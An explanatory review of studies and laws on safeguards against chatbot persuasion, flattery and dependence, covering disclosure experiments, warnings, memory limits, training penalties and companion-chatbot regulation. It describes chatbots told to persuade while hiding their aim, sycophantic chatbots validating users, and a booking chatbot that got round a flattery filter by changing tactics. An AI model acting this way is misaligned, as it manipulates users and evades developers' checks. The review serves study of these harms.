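Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested two kinds of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot over two to six rounds of messages. The chatbot, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide this aim. Participants knew they were hearing from a campaign for the policy.

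The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the disclosure differed:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| An "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no measurable effect. The researchers could rule out an effect on persuasion of more than about 2 points in either direction, and the label didn't make people like the chatbot less or feel more manipulated. It probably failed because it told people something they already knew. Among participants who saw no label, 98% still said they had talked to an AI, and 30% mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

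The intent disclosure gave people new information on a card they saw before the chat. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it was supposed to hide its aim. During the chat, a banner reminded people that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion. The disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, with a plausible range from 4.4 to 9.2, after adjustment for people's earlier opinions. The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 policies.

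About a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure didn't remember it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

People who knew the chatbot's aim seem to have argued back more. About 15% of them explicitly disagreed, writing things such as "not convinced", compared with 7% of those who saw no disclosure. They weren't significantly angrier. They also sent slightly more messages, so leaving early doesn't explain why the chatbot lost its effect. In a real campaign, however, many people might read the disclosure and never start the conversation.

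The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People might be more alarmed to read that a chatbot was told to hide its aim than to read the aim itself. The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier AI had been especially persuasive, so the reduction in points may be smaller on other subjects.

### Habituation, false disclosures and lost persuasion

Participants saw the disclosure in a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that someone who sees the same banner every day may stop noticing it. In the invented example, a disclosure that halved both pushes would stop the stronger loop from growing, but the growth would resume once people ignored the disclosure. Showing it only when the subject or the sponsor changes might help people keep noticing it for longer, but testing this would take a trial lasting months.

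An operator could also make a false disclosure, such as publishing harmless instructions while using different ones, or describing a sales assistant as a health adviser. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. Auditors would need to test the chatbot's replies as well as read its instructions, because the instructions wouldn't show a slant that came from training. Even accurately disclosed instructions can be uninformative, as with X's guideline about "mainstream narratives".

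Disclosing the intent to persuade also weakens honest persuasion. The disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's effect, even though automated fact-checking rated 95.7% of its claims as accurate. This reduction may be useful when a campaign is hiding its purpose, but harmful when a health service is correcting a dangerous rumour about a medicine.

People who saw the intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more in favour of penalties for it. An honest campaign would therefore lose support that a dishonest one would keep unless someone caught it.

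### Warnings about persuasion and flattery

A general warning may be almost as useful as a specific disclosure. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read that language models can have motives besides accuracy and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The chatbot argued about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other.

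Warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). They did not significantly affect trust in generative AI as a whole. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a few points.

The 48% figure may overstate the warnings' effect. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved by about 8.4 points on average. That suggests a reduction closer to a quarter than a half, though this is a rough estimate because the two averages weight the results differently. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed yet.

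Still, this fits well with the UK experiment. Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little, but telling them that an AI may be trying to persuade them helps.

Warnings about flattery have been much less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

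Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to use it again. Moral trust fell by 0.16 to 0.18 SD. But participants remained about as convinced that they had been right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make changes. The effects on how right people felt were below 0.1 SD and could be due to chance. A small benefit is still possible, since the plausible range extends to about 0.2 SD.

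Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge a flattering chatbot more critically after a warning but still feel understood by it, and this feeling may be what changes their view of the quarrel. People may also think that flattery works on others but not on them. Knowing that a chatbot flatters them probably also helps people less than knowing that it is arguing for a tax, because they have to look for arguments against themselves rather than against the tax.

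Warnings seem to work better against an outside persuader than against the reinforcement of a person's own view. This seriously limits their use against feedback loops, many of which need no persuader. Warnings helped the simulated users in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, but not the real people who wrote with biased assistants.

### Slower replies, breaks and memory limits

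When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed in their experiments with debaters, its persuasive effect fell by about a third. Such a limit also gives people less information and makes them wait longer for it, even for unrelated requests such as recipes. A developer could apply the limit only to contested political subjects. It would probably do little against flattery, because a chatbot can flatter someone in a few words.

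Reminders to take a break are easier to introduce, and several laws now require them after two or three hours of continuous use. But session length may be the wrong thing to track. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to chatbots and how their use changes over time are better signs of dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot about their relationship for 20 minutes, six times a day, spends two hours on it without triggering a reminder.

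*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) treats reliance on emotional support as a problem when it becomes compulsive, pushes out other people or reduces the user's autonomy. It looks for signs of this in conversations over many sessions and doesn't set a limit on the amount of support. These signs are more relevant to a feedback loop than the amount is, since a person who also talks to friends has some protection. However, software has to examine months of private messages to find them, and it will sometimes misclassify a lonely week as dependence.

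Deleting a chatbot's memory stops it from carrying information from one session to the next, but the evidence that this interrupts a harmful loop is indirect. Memory seems to make ChatGPT slightly more sycophantic or partisan in some cases, but that doesn't show that turning it off would change what users believe. Deleting memory would also make the chatbot forget useful facts, such as a user's allergy, unless the software stored those separately from opinions.

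A limit on memory between sessions doesn't help within a long conversation, where the chatbot's earlier messages keep influencing its replies. Starting a new conversation removes those messages from the text the model reads. A chatbot could start one automatically when a conversation reaches a certain length, but the user would still have the same belief and could restate it in the first message.

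### Other sources, opposing arguments and other people

A chatbot could also prompt users to check its claims elsewhere. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that added warnings about possible risks to people's real ChatGPT and Claude conversations. Paid US participants saw the warnings for about a week. The researchers compared that week with another one, so any change could have come from different tasks or from participants knowing the study was about risk. They didn't establish whether the warnings were accurate or changed what people did afterwards.

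Prompting people to consult outside sources is a plausible safeguard because outside information slows the spiral in simulations. But frequent prompts may annoy people, and they might consult a source that the same chatbot recommended.

Several experiments have tested chatbots that offer opposing views. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared chatbots that agreed with people, stayed neutral or challenged them, all in the same tone. The neutral chatbot helps separate the effects of flattery and criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people tend to prefer flattery to pushback, so users may abandon a chatbot that challenges them.

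Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, instead of arguing, a chatbot could present several perspectives or ask questions that help users think through their situation. In the earlier example of a quarrel between colleagues, it could ask the user how the other person would describe what happened. This approach seems less likely than a counterargument to annoy people or talk them out of a true belief. It would still need testing with people who keep pressing the chatbot to agree.

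Some users already try to reduce chatbot flattery themselves. About 8% of the discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) were about custom instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Users also asked it to find blind spots in their views, ignored the flattering parts of its replies or moved to a competitor. These remedies depend on people noticing and disliking the flattery, so they are least likely to help someone who finds it convincing.

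Referral to another person could restore an outside check. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), which examines how people use chatbots in mental health crises, recommends that a chatbot act as a bridge to human support and watch for signs of over-reliance, such as repeatedly disclosing a crisis or avoiding other people for a long time. Because this is a recommendation, not a trial, it can't show how many people would follow a chatbot's referral. A poorly designed referral could do harm if a chatbot gives only a phone number to someone who turned to it at three in the morning because nobody else was awake.

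### Changing how companies train chatbots

Training a model to flatter less doesn't require users to notice anything. It also seems more effective than a warning, since people in the study by Cheng and colleagues were clearly less sure they had been right after talking to a non-sycophantic chatbot.

But a penalty for flattery works only on behaviour that the developer's tests can detect, and the booking chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues got round a filter by changing tactics. Developers would therefore need to test conversations lasting weeks and compare how a model behaves with different kinds of users. Reducing flattery also has a commercial cost, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.

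Developers can also give less weight to ratings, hearts and return visits in training, which limited the changes in Meta's chatbot. Another option is to penalize a system for changing users' preferences, but this reduced engagement in simulations by Carroll and colleagues. Removing user feedback altogether would go too far, because developers also learn from it when a reply is useless or wrong.

Delaying the rating might be a better compromise. A chatbot could ask a week later whether its advice about a quarrel had helped. By then the user might have heard the other side, but they might also have become more attached to the chatbot's version of events. Delay helps most when evidence from outside the conversation can show that the advice was wrong.

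### Separating advice from advertising

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that restricting how a chatbot promotes products works better than labelling the products. Labels and a warning made little difference, but fewer than half as many people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot described every book neutrally as when it tried to persuade them.

Participants don't seem to have made much use of the labels. Learning afterwards which books were sponsored put about as many of them off their book as it did people who had seen no labels. If they had already taken sponsorship into account, it should have put off fewer of them.

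A company could have one system write the advice without any information about sponsors, and put adverts in a separate box. Advertisers could still pay to be seen, but not to change the reasons the chatbot gives in its answer. This would probably reduce advertising income, and auditors would have to check that the advice and advertising systems were really separate. It would also not remove any preference for a product that the model had learned during training.

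### Filtering AI text and offering several models

Removing AI-written pages from training data would weaken the feedback loop that runs through public text. Suppose 240 of every 1,000 web pages contain AI text, in line with Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24%. A filter that removes 90% of the AI pages and wrongly removes 1% of the human pages would leave 24 AI pages and about 752 human ones. The share of AI pages would drop from 24% to about 3%.

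Filtering AI-generated text out of training data can stop a model from learning directly from other models, but it doesn't break the loop in which people adopt an AI's opinion and pass it on. If a chatbot persuades someone to support a tax and they write a post about it in their own words, the post will pass the filter. A strict filter might also remove a lot of writing by people who use AI only to correct their grammar.

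The same problem affects feedback from users. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an AI-text detector on their participants' written answers and chat messages, and it flagged 6% of participants. The rate rose from under 1% for the shortest texts to 19% for the longest. Detectors may miss AI use in short texts, or people who use AI may write more. A developer who trains on supposedly human messages will probably train on some AI text too.

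Giving people a choice of models currently offers limited protection because models from different companies have similar biases. People may also choose the model that agrees with them most. A chatbot that showed answers from two models only when they disagreed could draw attention to uncertainty, but when the models agreed, a shared error might look more convincing.

### What the law requires

Most laws on AI influence regulate what a chatbot does or discloses in a single conversation. The few that address gradual influence mainly cover companion chatbots or children.

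| Law | Applies from | Main requirements | Addresses gradual influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No manipulative techniques that seriously distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Possibly, if the harm is significant |
| EU political advertising regulation | 10 October 2025 | Identify political adverts, name sponsors and explain targeting | No |
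| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Tell users of AI companions that they aren't human, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Only through reminders in long sessions |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Similar duties, plus break reminders for known minors | Only through reminders in long sessions |
| China's rules on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | No excessive catering to users or encouragement of dependence | Yes, for services offering ongoing emotional interaction |
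| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | No |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | No flattery, claims of friendship or use of personal details from earlier sessions with minors | Yes, for minors |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. The Act covers distortion that is an effect of the system, even if it was not the aim. Its preamble also mentions harms that accumulate over time.

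Article 5 could in principle cover a feedback loop, but it would be hard to show that a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings used a "purposefully manipulative" technique. A 2-point shift in one person's political views would also rarely cause that person significant harm, even if the same shift across millions of people changed an election.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, such a label had no measurable effect on persuasion. It may still be useful where people can't easily recognise an AI, such as on a phone call. The researchers think the EU regulation on political advertising is a better model because it requires adverts to name their sponsor. If personal data was used to decide who sees an advert, the regulation also requires the main reasons for showing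 it to that person. They say, however, that it doesn't cover AI chatbots.

### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York's Article 47 covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship. Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025) explains that the definition includes remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must tell users at the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they aren't talking to a person. Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

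California's SB 243 requires a similar notice when a user could mistake the chatbot for a person. Operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*. From 2027, operators must report each year on crisis referrals and their procedures for suicide and self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). Those reports could improve crisis support, but they won't show whether a chatbot has gradually changed its users' beliefs.

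New York's Article 48, which the governor signed in October 2026, goes much further. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists 12 categories of forbidden features for users under 18. A chatbot may not flatter them, state personal opinions, encourage them to keep conversations secret or use information about their health or private life from an earlier session. It also may not maximise engagement in ways that override its safety rules.

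These bans target agreement, memory, isolation and engagement, which are all links in a feedback loop. But the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, and they will be hard to separate from ordinary encouragement. The ban on using earlier personal information could also stop a chatbot from remembering that a teenager had an eating disorder. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) reports penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and individuals can't sue under it.

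### China's rules and enforcement so far

China's rules come closest to regulating gradual influence on adults. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater excessively to users, encourage emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. They may not design a service to replace social contact or control users' psychology. They must let users leave easily, without the chatbot trying to continue the conversation, and must get separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from chats.

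Latham & Watkins say the two-hour reminder is required for users who show signs of dependence, whereas Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes it as a general requirement, with separate pop-ups for signs of dependence.

The rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, so they don't clearly cover a general assistant that flatters a person for months unless it also offers ongoing emotional interaction. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to stop the service. Xinhua reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's major AI platforms, suspended their AI agent features shortly before the rules took effect.

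The most prominent US enforcement so far relies on older laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection law, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Earlier, 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" replies might break such laws. New York's and California's companion-chatbot laws seem to have led to no public cases yet.

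General consumer law covers ordinary assistants as well as companion chatbots. But a state still has to prove what the chatbot did and what harm followed, which is difficult if the harm built up over hundreds of acceptable replies. A duty to test for changes in users' beliefs, both before and after release, would address this more directly, but none of these laws explicitly imposes one.

### The safeguards compared

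| Safeguard | Link it cuts | Strength of evidence | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Chatbot's message to person's opinion | Strong evidence of little effect in chats | False sense of protection |
| Intent disclosure | Chatbot's message to person's opinion | Strong for one conversation, unknown over months | Weakens honest persuasion |
| General warning about persuasion | Chatbot's message to person's opinion | Moderate for one conversation | May weaken honest persuasion |
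| Warning about flattery | Chatbot's agreement to person's certainty | Fairly strong evidence of little effect | Lowers trust without protecting people |
| Shorter, slower replies | Chatbot's message to person's opinion | Good for one conversation | Less useful information |
| Break reminders | One message or session to the next | Weak | Miss frequent short use |
| Memory limits and resets | Person's changed opinion to chatbot's next reply | Weak and indirect | Chatbot forgets useful facts |
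| Prompts to check another source | Reliance on a single source | Weak | People may start ignoring them |
| Opposing arguments or questions | Chatbot's agreement to person's certainty | Mixed | Can weaken true beliefs or drive users away |
| Referral to a person | Reliance on a single source | Weak, mostly recommendations | May leave people without immediate support |
| Penalties for flattery in training | Users' approval to the next model | Moderate for obvious flattery | Some users find the chatbot cold |
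| Limits on engagement signals | Users' reactions to the next model | Mostly simulations | Lower engagement |
| Neutral descriptions of sponsored products | Sponsor's aim to chatbot's advice | Good for one small purchase | Less advertising income |
| Filtering AI text from training data | Public text to the next model | Little direct evidence | Removes some human writing |
| Choice of models | One shared slant to many people | Weak, because models are similar | Users may choose the most flattering model |
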